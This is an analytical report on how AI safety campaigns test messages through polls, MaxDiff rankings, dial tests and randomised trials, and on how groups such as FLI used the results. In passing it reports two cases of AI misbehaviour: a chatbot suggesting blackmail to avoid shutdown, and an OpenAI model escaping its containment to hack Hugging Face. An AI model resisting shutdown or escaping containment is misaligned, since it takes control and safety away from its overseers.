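# How AI safety campaigns have used message-testing results in practice

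## How campaigns test messages and what counts as using the results

AI safety campaigns try to persuade the public and governments to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence. Some are present harms, which people can already see or expect soon, such as lost jobs or chatbots that hurt children. Others are further off, especially extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans. The danger a campaign leads with is its framing. To help choose a framing, some campaigns run message tests, which are studies that compare wordings or arguments to see which are most likely to convince an audience or make it act.

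Message testing is fairly new in AI safety campaigns. For about a decade the movement's wealthy donors paid mainly for work on elite institutions, and the push to reach a mass audience came later, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). In 2023 Yanni, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk discuss strategy, asked whether anyone was testing public messages. The only answer pointed to a small Dutch group. A message can do well on one measure and badly on another, and Yanni's question listed five that a test might use: whether people remember the message and know who sent it, whether they act on it, whether it improves their opinion of the topic or the sender, whether they notice it, and what it brings to mind.

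### The organisations

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that aims to steer powerful technology away from extreme, large-scale risks, according to *Our mission*. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polls Americans about advanced AI and publishes the results for policymakers, journalists and the public, most recently in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit run by marketing veterans, looks for the groups of people most likely to take civic action on AI. Its survey report *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) is about these groups. ControlAI is a British non-profit that warns that superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, could cause human extinction. It pays YouTube creators to spread this warning.

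The other two are networks of super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and federal preemption, a national rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic. It launched some months after Leading the Future to counter it, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave its millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money be spent on elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*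 (Stan, 2026).

### The instruments

In a plain poll, everyone in a sample answers the same question and the pollster counts the answers. AIPI polled 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026, and 56% of them said they were more concerned than excited about the growth of AI. That is a reading of opinion on the day, give or take the 4.2 points that AIPI reports as its margin of error. The margin covers only the luck of the draw. AIPI found its respondents through online panels that people choose to join, and such people may differ from everyone else in ways that weighting by age, education or past vote does not fix. (AIPI replies that the polling company YouGov re-ran some of its questions in 2023 and got close to the same results.)

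The larger problem for a campaigner is that people agree easily with survey statements. In the same survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but the question didn't mention how the switch would work or any drawbacks. A high level of support also doesn't measure salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the problems people care about. In Seismic's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) treats that gap between worry and priority as the movement's central problem. Seismic produced the paper with the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

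A split-sample test measures how wording affects survey answers. The survey software randomly assigns respondents to two halves, each half reads a different version of a question, and everything else stays the same. Because the assignment is random, a large enough gap between the halves can be attributed to the wording, but with 500 people in each half, a gap of up to about six percentage points could be due to chance.

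Careful researchers add preparation and checks to this design. The FrameWorks Institute, a US non-profit that studies how to communicate social issues, had found in earlier interviews that the public had little grasp of what AI is. So before its experiments for *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), it ran a pilot survey with 250 participants to find a definition of AI that respondents would understand in the same way. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants stated their views before and after reading a packet of articles that did or did not describe AI in human terms. Another group read articles about severe, society-wide dangers, to check that the study could detect a change in views. If even those articles had changed nobody's views, a finding that subtle changes of wording had no effect would mean very little.

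The comparison fails when more than the wording changes. AIPI, which used split samples for several of its questions, reports that support for federal oversight of AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings. That spread is a good reason not to trust any single number, but wording alone does not account for it, because the questions also differed in what they proposed and how people could answer. One proposed national-security testing and another mandatory safety standards, and some offered two options while others asked for a yes or no.

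A forced choice makes respondents pick between two opposed statements. This partly corrects for how easily people agree with a statement shown alone, but it measures only their preference between those two options. AIPI's questions on data centres show how much the result can depend on the alternative. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of respondents chose to ban data centres, compared with 38% for the identically worded ban when the alternative was a data centre under AI guardrails. Both figures are legitimate. A group that wants a ban will quote the first and a group that wants guardrails will quote the second, and a reader who sees only one can't tell how much it depends on the alternative offered.

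MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling, extends the idea to a long list of messages. Respondents pick the most and least compelling messages from a small set, then do the same with other sets. Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. They showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four and asked which message would make them most likely to do something such as sign a petition, so each message appeared roughly 3,500 times. Unlike a rating scale, MaxDiff doesn't let respondents give every message top marks.

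The simplest way to score the answers is to count them. Sawtooth Software's *Counting Analysis*, a manual page from a company that sells MaxDiff tools, divides the number of times people chose an item by the number of times they saw it. Subtracting the "worst" share from the "best" share gives the score:

score = (times picked best − times picked worst) ÷ times shown

In an invented example, respondents see a message 1,000 times, pick it as best 350 times and as worst 150 times, and pick it as neither the other 500 times. Its score is (350 − 150) ÷ 1,000 = +0.20. Scores range from −1, for a message picked as worst every time, to +1, for one picked as best every time. The formula is crude, but Marley, Islam and Hawkins (2016) traced scores of this type to a formal model of how people choose. A different summary, however, fitted several data sets better.

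Such scores are relative. Every set produces one "best" and one "worst", so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores average exactly zero, and at least one must be negative unless they all tie. A test of 18 messages will therefore produce several negative scores and several positive ones, whether the messages are all strong or all weak. A negative score means that people preferred the other messages in that test. The message may still persuade people, and it could score above zero against weaker messages. Sawtooth Software's *Anchored MaxDiff* describes a remedy, an added line that separates items people consider important from items they do not.

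A score of zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean that a message divides people or that they have no strong view of it. A message picked as best in 250 of 1,000 showings and as worst in another 250 scores the same as one never picked as either. When Trippenbach and colleagues set aside one unpopular message about mental health, the remaining two averaged zero because respondents chose them as best and as worst about equally often. A campaign aimed at a particular audience might want a message that divides people, but it couldn't identify one from the average score alone.

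For a speech or video, a dial test works better than testing a list of sentences. Participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see where reactions to the script improve or worsen. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds of dial tests that Engagious, a US research firm, ran in July and August 2026, with conservative and liberal men and women in separate groups. The firm rewrote the script between rounds. Dial tests are good at finding lines that get a weak response, but they can't show what share of the country would react the same way, because the groups are small and not chosen to represent the public. Engagious published its conclusions without the number of participants or the dial scores, so outsiders can't judge how large any reaction was.

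None of these methods shows that a message changes what people do, though a randomised trial comes closest. To test an advertisement, researchers randomly assign people to watch either it or something unrelated, then ask everyone the same questions or offer everyone the same chance to act. The difference between the groups' responses is the advertisement's average effect. The same design works for written material. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British research group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised study in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. The LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that more than a quarter of them had signed a real petition by the end. A real signature is better evidence than a promise to sign, though signing at the end of a survey takes only a few seconds.

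A trial cannot establish whether a message will work outside it. Participants watch because the researchers asked them to, but at home they would scroll past. In a crowdfunding proposal to test messages in Britain and the United States, Social Change Lab listed this as one way the project could fail, since messages that succeed in controlled settings might mobilise nobody in the real world (Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*). One way to address this is to test messages inside a live campaign. In *Tell, don't ask*, Shreedhar (2026) did this with the protest group Extinction Rebellion, designing and evaluating a social media campaign on climate change.

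Much testing is more casual than this. The YouTube creator Drew Spartz told The Philadelphia Inquirer that one of his videos flopped at first. It covered an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid shutdown. After Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", the video went on to get 10 million views. The new word may have increased views, but no second audience saw the old title over the same days, so nobody can separate the word's effect from that of timing or YouTube's recommendations.

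### Choosing words and showing support

Campaigns use surveys in two ways. The first is testing to choose words, where the campaign uses the results to help decide what to say and keeps them internal or shares them with allies. The second is polling to show support, where it publishes the results to convince lawmakers, journalists or the public that a demand is popular. A legislator who wonders whether a vote for AI rules will be unpopular with constituents wants to see the figures for each party, and AIPI supplies them.

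Choosing a message and showing public support call for different questions. To choose a message, a campaign wants to test vivid, slanted versions against each other, and it learns as much from the failures as from the winner. Showing support requires questions that a hostile reader would accept as fair, which is why AIPI stresses that it balanced its wording and publishes every question in full. Problems arise when a group presents the results of message tests as evidence of public support, because the response to a winning message is a poor measure of what the public wants.

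One survey can still serve both purposes. AIPI published its eight framings to argue that support for oversight doesn't depend on how the question is worded. A speechwriter could use the same chart to find the contrast that draws the largest majority, but we can't tell from the publication alone whether anyone has.

### Documented and inferred use

The use of a message test is documented if the campaign, or people who worked on it, say that the test shaped the campaign's language. It is inferred if only timing, shared staff or similar wording links the test to that language.

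The distinction matters because AI campaigns have many other reasons for choosing their messages. Suppose a group starts advertising about children a few months after Trippenbach and colleagues reported that messages about children test well. The group may have read the paper, but it may equally have read the news. The same paper shows that internet searches about AI and suicide rose sharply in August 2025, when the press covered the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. A shared topic is therefore weak evidence on its own that a group used the results. It is stronger evidence if an unusual phrase appears first in a test and then in an advertisement, and stronger still if the same pollster worked on both, but all of these remain inferences.

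Some statements about message testing don't establish that a campaign used the results. Evitable, a non-profit that wants to end the race to superintelligence, says its early work includes testing ways to deliver its message, but this documents only a test, not a result or a change in wording. Engagious says its first round of sessions led it to rewrite its script, which documents an effect on the next test but not whether any campaign used the script. In its funding proposal, Social Change Lab promised messaging advice to at least two major AI advocacy organisations, but that doesn't show that any organisation changed its slogan. Even a plain statement that a campaign used test results should be read with some care, since consultants gain from overstating a test's influence and campaigners who want to sound sincere gain from playing it down.

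Direct statements are scarce because campaigns seldom publish their internal tests. One likely reason is that a full set of results would show opponents which arguments fail. Campaigns study their opponents in the same way. Engagious, for example, also tested an optimistic script of the kind the other side might use and listed its weak points. Another reason is that the client who pays for research usually decides who sees it, and Engagious named no client. A third is embarrassment, since a warning about the end of humanity loses force if the audience learns that the wording beat 17 others in a survey.

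*Messages, frames and messengers*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a communications worker from the climate field, points to Climate Outreach, a British charity that researches what moves different parts of the public and publishes the results as a free toolkit. The writer found no equivalent for AI safety and predicted that at least one organisation would build one for its own use, but that nobody would build an open one for the whole field. Published tests therefore come disproportionately from people trying to persuade the rest of the movement. Trippenbach and colleagues, for example, published theirs in a paper that urges campaigners to stop leading with extinction.

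## Describing the danger through extinction, jobs, children or real incidents

Campaigners who tested messages in 2023 mainly wanted to know whether the extinction argument could convince the public at all. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, ran ten surveys of Americans and Dutch people, with 50 participants in each. Participants listed the events that might wipe out humanity in the next century and estimated how likely AI was to do it. They then read a news article or watched a video about the danger and answered the same questions again. Their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On average, 40% of participants moved AI up their list or added it, with results ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. Videos did better than articles.

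These figures probably overstate the material's effect. No comparison group watched something unrelated, so the results include any effect of answering the same question twice, the second time just after a video had made the expected answer obvious. The Observatory also counted people who moved AI up the list as successes and people who moved it down as unchanged, so a group that answered carelessly both times would have appeared to learn something. With 50 people per item, each share has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, which is precise enough to separate the strongest item from the weakest but not to rank those in between. The Observatory didn't check how long the effect lasted, and in its write-up it called for more research and didn't describe a change to any campaign.

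The Campaign for AI Safety, also active that year, compared names for the technology. It reportedly found that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. This difference would matter to a campaign seeking support from both parties, but it is only suggestive unless the test included several hundred respondents from each.

Longer exposure can produce a bigger shift. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from AI, if developers proceed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and the estimates of people who knew less about the subject tended to change more. But the audience was very different from the average voter, because these people had chosen to attend and at least half of them put the risk at 50% or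 higher beforehand.

People who give the extinction argument some attention tend to rate the danger higher, at least for a while. A campaign needs to know whether they would then do anything about it, and whether hearing about a different danger would have moved them more.

### The case for leading with present harms

Trippenbach and colleagues make the fullest argument for starting with something other than extinction. When the public cares little about an issue, they argue, lobbyists and officials settle it among themselves, which in the United States in 2025 was likely to favour the technology companies. Campaigners therefore have to make AI a higher priority for the public, and they give three psychological reasons why talking about extinction is a poor way to do that. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI rapidly improving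 itself feels far-fetched. They also engage best with information they can connect to their own lives, which is hard to do with a machine takeover.

A teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot is much easier to imagine than human extinction, especially for a parent. Trippenbach and colleagues point to Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through years of expert warnings and an international summit, then rose when the press covered such deaths in August 2025. The timing fits their argument, but searches follow the news closely, and a few weeks of curiosity doesn't show that a movement is forming. Their psychological claims also rest on research into other subjects, and they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects in messages about AI.

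Nuclear weapons are an awkward precedent for the idea that people are reluctant to think about death. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion even though it was a very blunt reminder of death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, so the threat was not remote from their experience. This is a fair reply, but it concedes that the reluctance may not be fixed. If a real event can make people willing to think about mass death, warnings about AI might start to work once there is an event to point to.

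### The ranking of October 2025

The team checked its argument using its MaxDiff survey of 1,063 Americans, run on 20 and 21 October 2025. The messages covered six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The team kept the messages similar in length, recruited respondents through five online panels, and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

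Each message was shown about 3,500 times, which is a lot for a survey of that size. On the simple score, which runs from −1 to +1, chance could move a message's result by about 0.02 either way if every showing counted as a separate opinion, or by about 0.04 if each person gave the same verdict every time they saw the message. The actual margin is somewhere between the two, and weighting widens it a little. Any gap much larger than that reflects a real preference among the people who answered.

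When the team averaged the scores by theme, jobs ranked first and children second. Scores for the three messages about children also varied least, so a campaigner who chose that theme would be less likely to pick a weak one. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, perhaps because of security worries at the time. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk ranked last. For jobs and children, messages that stated the risk plainly scored higher than those that appealed to popular agreement or told a story.

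Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues nonetheless state in their abstract, and in a summary for the Centre for Future Generations, that it did worst across all demographics. Older respondents, particularly those over 65 with adult children, responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children. Women favoured the children theme more than men did, and even people without children ranked it second. Inequality did best with people aged 25 to 34, while messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

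The team also ran focus groups, which cast some doubt on the survey's ranking of jobs as the top message. Participants cared a great deal about work, but they rarely connected a threat to their own job with political action, and often saw it as their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position. People who chose the jobs message in the survey may have felt the same way, because the survey asked which message would make them most likely to act, and people don't always predict that well. When discussing children, participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots.

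### What last place can prove

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude from these results that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. The test can't show that, because MaxDiff scores are relative and one theme had to come last. To show that the theme was ineffective, the team would have needed to compare what people did after reading about it with what a group that read no message did.

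The survey also used only three sentences to test the theme of extinction. One unpopular message lowered the average for mental health, and three badly written ones could have lowered the average for extinction. The remedy is to test more messages on each theme, since surveying ten thousand more people would only measure responses to the same three sentences more precisely. Trippenbach and colleagues list the small number of messages as a limitation of their work.

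An average is also a poor guide for a movement, because a small minority can achieve a lot if its members are active enough. The Seismic Foundation had used its earlier survey of five countries to sort the public into twenty segments, then picked out those that combined worry about AI with a habit of civic action. The team recommends starting with two of these. One is the World Guardians, estimated at 31.2 million people, who vote often, sign petitions, and worry more about the wider world than about their own jobs. They are also relatively open to talk of existential risk. But the published breakdown of the October test covers groups such as parents, age bands and Trump voters, not these segments, so campaigners can't use it to learn which message works best on the people the team most wants to reach.

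The team recommends that campaigners talk about "Children & Relationships", but none of the six themes it tested was about relationships. The evidence for including relationships comes mostly from polls about worry. In Seismic's survey, 60% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. But when researchers in Britain measured willingness to act, they found that worry did not reliably predict it.

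### The British trial

Social Change Lab's preregistered randomised trial of March 2026 scored eleven harms on an index of willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports several of the scores, which are easiest to interpret alongside the American ranking.

| Danger | American ranking, October 2025 | British trial, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | not on the list | 100 |
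| Jobs | first of six | 58 |
| Relationships | not on the list | 38 |
| Children | second of six | no separate score |
| Extinction | last of six | 14 |

Extinction came last in both tests, which used different methods in different countries, so poor wording in three sentences is less likely to explain the result. This is the best evidence so far that campaigns seeking a mass following should open with something else. The results are less consistent about what should replace it. The American test left out the harm that ranked first in Britain, and the British test did not score children separately, although they did very well in America. Both tests included jobs, which did much worse in the second, as the focus groups had suggested they might.

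The top score on the index is exactly 100, which suggests that the index measures each harm against the strongest one. If so, the score of 14 for extinction does not mean that 14% of readers would act, or that reading about extinction had no effect. The published figure for signatures on the real petition combines everyone in the trial, including people who had read about extinction, so it can't show which harms led more people to sign. The order of the harms therefore rests on what people said they were willing to do. If each of the 3,467 participants read about one harm, there were roughly 315 readers per harm, and a gap of about eight points between two harms on a yes-or-no question could be due to chance. A trial of that size can separate the strongest harms from the weakest, but it provides little evidence about the order of harms with similar scores.

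The lab also found that anger predicted willingness to act, while anxiety did not. People were more willing to act on harms that had already begun and on harms to others, especially people they felt responsible for. These findings are useful to a speechwriter, but the lab randomised what people read, not how they felt. People who are already inclined to protest may get angry more easily, in which case a script designed to provoke anger would recruit fewer people than the correlation suggests.

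Surprisingly, reading about AI-enabled warfare raised people's concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. This may be because warfare gives readers a mechanism, while "AI could kill everyone" leaves them to work out how. If so, even a campaign that aims only to make people worry about extinction might do better to open with something else.

Rankings like these also go out of date quickly. During the trial, a scandal arose over people using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to create fake nude images. In the week when coverage peaked, anger about child safety rose sharply in participants' written answers. The American results are due for replacement. The lab's proposal on Manifund covered both Britain and the United States, but only the British figures have appeared, so American campaigners still depend on a ranking with no control group.

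Turnout and signature counts are harder to interpret than survey results. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts the roughly 300 people who joined an extinction-focused march by the campaign group PauseAI in London with the more than 1,800 who signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, but marching takes most of a day and signing a petition takes a minute. Care2's petition *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, an appeal to the US Senate from autumn 2026, collected 29,455 signatures, about 16 times as many as the data centre petition. However, Care2 could ask the whole country, while the Pennsylvania campaigners had one town. Without knowing how many people saw each petition, nobody can say which danger persuaded a larger share of them.

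### A real incident in place of expert warnings

In its dial tests of July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious covered present and catastrophic harms in one script, rather than treating them as alternatives. It expected that audiences would be more willing to listen to a speaker on catastrophic harms if the speaker raised present ones first. The script began with jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy, then moved on to emerging problems and finally to future ones: humans using AI to cause a catastrophe or to gain control over others, and AI itself becoming a threat. It ended with six policies, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

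In the July round, the script failed to make catastrophe plausible. It relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run companies that build advanced AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious doesn't give their reasons, but they may have distrusted the three men for selling the technology they warn about.

Between the July and August rounds, the full story emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the incident and reports a sizeable persuasive effect in August. Most participants had not heard of the hack, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July no longer did. This roughly fits the nuclear precedent, in which viewers of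 *The Day After* could connect their fear to a real event, Hiroshima. The hack gave participants a real event too, though on a far smaller scale.

It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the incident, because Engagious changed other things too. It replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber, which had been ineffective, with the argument that AI is dehumanising. It also added an admission to the new script that the risk sounds like science fiction, after which participants began to mention *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The groups were small, and people kept reading the news between rounds. The hack had become a political story, and MF Strategies' newsletter on political campaigning, *The Impact*, covered it in the same issue as a new bill in Congress called the AI Kill Switch Act. Most participants hadn't heard of the hack, so coverage of it can't account for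 much of the change, but other news about AI might.

The incident may also have worked because it was vivid, whether or not it was real. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people read either statistics about AI risks or a story about an individual victim. Every story raised concern. The most compelling one, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one the researchers had invented, while the others came from news reports. This counts against the idea that people respond only to harms that have already happened, and it fits the British result about warfare, where a clear mechanism seemed to help. But the researchers measured concern, and readers can be moved by a story without believing it will come true. The conservatives in the dial tests were judging whether a political argument was plausible, which is a harder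 test for an invented example to pass. An experiment using a real and an invented incident, each in a dry and a vivid version, could separate the effect of vividness from the effect of being real.

The FrameWorks Institute also recommends concrete examples from real life. It advises communicators to describe harm to communities, especially marginalised ones, so that people come to see AI rules as a matter of social justice. Engagious built its script to win over conservatives as well as liberals, and chose a hacking incident instead.

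The dial tests also do not show that the order of the script mattered, because Engagious describes no version that opened with the hack or left out the present harms. In July, Engagious found that participants supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign that wants only those policies could therefore apparently leave out the future problems and lose little. A campaign to stop companies from building superintelligence cannot leave them out, because lost jobs and harmful chatbots are not an obvious reason for such a drastic step.

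The script's description of the remedy also mattered. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that China would not hold back if the United States did, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals liked the rules but doubted that companies would obey them or that the government could enforce them competently.

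### From narrow harms to broad rules

The least certain step in the case for leading with present harms is turning public support into rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If a campaign about children or jobs wins support but doesn't produce such rules, it will fail the people who started it to prevent catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues think it can produce them. Public anger about chatbot suicides could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability, and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help with larger dangers.

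*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives a British example. After the death of Molly Russell, a girl to whom Instagram had recommended harmful content, a coroner partly blamed what she had seen online. The campaign that followed helped to produce the Online Safety Act, which ministers have since extended several times, including to AI chatbots. A narrow harm therefore led to a broad law, but the extensions mostly cover related problems, such as intimate images and harmful chatbot conversations. Extending the law to testing whether an advanced model could escape human control would still be a large step. California passed a law on companion chatbots and another on catastrophic risk in the same session, but that alone doesn't show that the first helped the second.

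Both works describe this step as unproven. The danger is that legislators respond to worried parents with age limits and parental controls, and the pressure then fades. Environmental harm, the strongest theme in the British trial, may be even harder to convert into safety requirements for AI models. People who object to a data centre's use of water and power can win by blocking its construction, and the company can then build it elsewhere without changing how it tests its models.

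There is less evidence for the opposite worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, in which stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. The argument for leading with present harms doesn't depend on that worry, since a campaign gets only one opening line whatever else its audience cares about. But the argument applies mainly to the mass public. The same post credits ControlAI, which leads with extinction, with persuading more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back safety measures.

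### Who took the advice

As far as the public record shows, no campaign has said that any of these tests changed its wording. The tests have most clearly influenced other people's arguments. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* uses the British trial and the three psychological reasons from Trippenbach and colleagues to urge campaigners to change their opening. It also shows how claims can change when they are repeated. It says the third reason is that a story needs a hero and a victim, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues argued that people have no personal experience to connect extinction to. It also reports that Seismic found concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, while Trippenbach and colleagues, citing the same survey, describe that concern as steady at around 60%.

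Other links are inferred. The Future of Life Institute's advertisements about children and workers cover the same themes as the advice, and the institute and Seismic are both listed as supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). But so are ControlAI and PauseAI, which kept warning about extinction, so supporting the same declaration is little evidence that groups use the same wording. A kill switch appears in both the Engagious script and the title of the bill in Congress, but this is also weak evidence, because the AI Policy Institute had already asked voters about a guaranteed off switch in June, before the first dial test. The sponsor of the dial tests is unknown, so nobody can check whether it later used the August script.

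At least one campaign, Care2's, did the opposite of what Engagious recommends. Its petition opens with a warning from Anthropic researchers, then cites Amodei, Altman and Musk, whom Engagious had dropped from its script a few weeks earlier. Care2 may never have seen the dial tests. It may also have been writing for people more like the liberals in the dial-test groups, who had found the three men fairly convincing.

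## Open letters and the demand to ban superintelligence

A petition or open letter needs to describe a danger and make a demand, and people can accept one but reject the other. Organisers can poll the public on a demand before or after publishing it. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published its warning about extinction in 2023, and polling followed. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) already had survey results when it launched its call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025.

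### The extinction statement of 2023

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Prominent AI researchers and company executives signed it. On 2 and 3 June, Rethink Priorities, a think tank and research consultancy, asked US adults whether they agreed with the statement; 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. The statement was already public, so the poll cannot have influenced its wording.

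Rethink Priorities then showed the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. This time 31.2% disagreed. Moss and Sleegers (2023), in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, sorted the comments of those who disagreed by theme, and a comment could fall under several. The most common objection was that other problems mattered more (36%), followed by the views that AI would not cause extinction (23.4%) and that it was not a threat yet (21.6%). Smaller groups expected humans to stay in control (8.8%), pointed to AI's benefits (8.8%) or thought AI incapable of such harm (5%). Only 2.9% dismissed the danger as science fiction. With roughly 340 people in this group, the first objection was clearly the most common, but the gap between the second and third was too small to rank them reliably.

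Many people who put other problems first objected to the statement's comparison with other threats. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. Someone can hold that view and still want strict rules for AI, so disagreement with the statement overstates opposition to its purpose. Moss and Sleegers warned that such comparisons might provoke a backlash, and asked whether a warning about severe harm would persuade more people than one about extinction. They also saw a case for the comparison, because readers might otherwise think the warning was about something milder, such as lost jobs.

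No campaign has said that it followed this advice about wording. FLI's 2025 statement contains no comparison with other threats and does not include the word "extinction". This is only weak evidence that the advice had an influence, because the statement also makes a different demand from the earlier one.

Rethink Priorities' press release *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* gives 7.9% as the share who thought AI was not yet a threat. In the research, 7.9% is the share who said both this and that other problems mattered more. The mistake made the "not yet" objection look about a third as common as it was.

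### The survey and the statement of October 2025

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults that the public affairs firm ran for FLI between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a definition of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, and that many researchers thought it could follow within months or even weeks of "expert-level AI", which would match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. The description ended with proponents' expectations of enormous benefits and critics' warnings of extreme risks.

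The survey covered both sides more fully than most campaign polls do. Respondents rated a list of benefits as reasons to develop superhuman AI and a list of risks as reasons not to, and 67% thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to build it. When asked how companies should develop it, if at all, they answered as follows.

| View of superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
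| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Remainder | 4% |

Bryson Gillette called the first two groups "not bought in" to development under current conditions, and together they make up the 64% that FLI publicised. The survey also found 64% support for an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. For expert-level AI, 57% were not bought in, but only 17% thought nobody should ever develop it.

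FLI published its summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), on 19 October. Later that month it launched the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and five Nobel laureates.

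Campaigns normally use polls to show that their demands are popular. Here, the second condition makes public support part of the demand, and the survey is evidence that companies have not met it. The statement does not define "strong" or specify who would measure buy-in and with what question. The survey also suggests that meeting the first condition could help meet the second. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the 34% who wanted confirmation first might drop their objection. Together with the 16% who already accepted development, they would bring support to about half the public, with 30% still opposed. A company and FLI could then disagree about whether that support was strong enough.

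### How the press release used the poll

FLI cited the survey in the headline of its press release, which announced the signatories' call "as Poll Shows Americans Don't Want It". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, wrote that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in. (FLI's website dates the release to March 2026, although the launch was in October 2025.) Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, complained that AI developers had never asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable. He added, "We did", but FLI had surveyed 2,000 Americans, not people worldwide.

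FLI's president, Max Tegmark, made the boldest claim when he said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure covers everyone except the 5% who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. It includes the 11% who were content with normal business development, the 16% with ambiguous views and the 4% in none of these groups. These people may well dislike a race, but fewer than two-thirds of respondents chose an answer that would hold the technology back.

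The release also describes the 5% as supporters of the unregulated status quo. Elsewhere, the survey had respondents rate several approaches to AI development separately, and 39% of the people who knew least about AI's abilities supported unrestricted development. That group was 15% of the sample, so its supporters alone were nearly 6% of all adults. Support for unregulated AI was therefore higher than 5% when people could support it without rejecting the alternatives. Separate ratings also help FLI's own demands. The 73% who supported slow, heavily regulated development overlap with the 64% who supported a pause, and regulation like that for software was more popular than the pause.

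In Bryson Gillette's report, the cautious answer is that companies should wait for confirmation that the technology can be controlled and made safe. A respondent might have thought that a government regulator or the company itself could confirm this. FLI's summary and press release also change this wording, to waiting for "scientific agreement", which is much closer to the statement's "scientific consensus".

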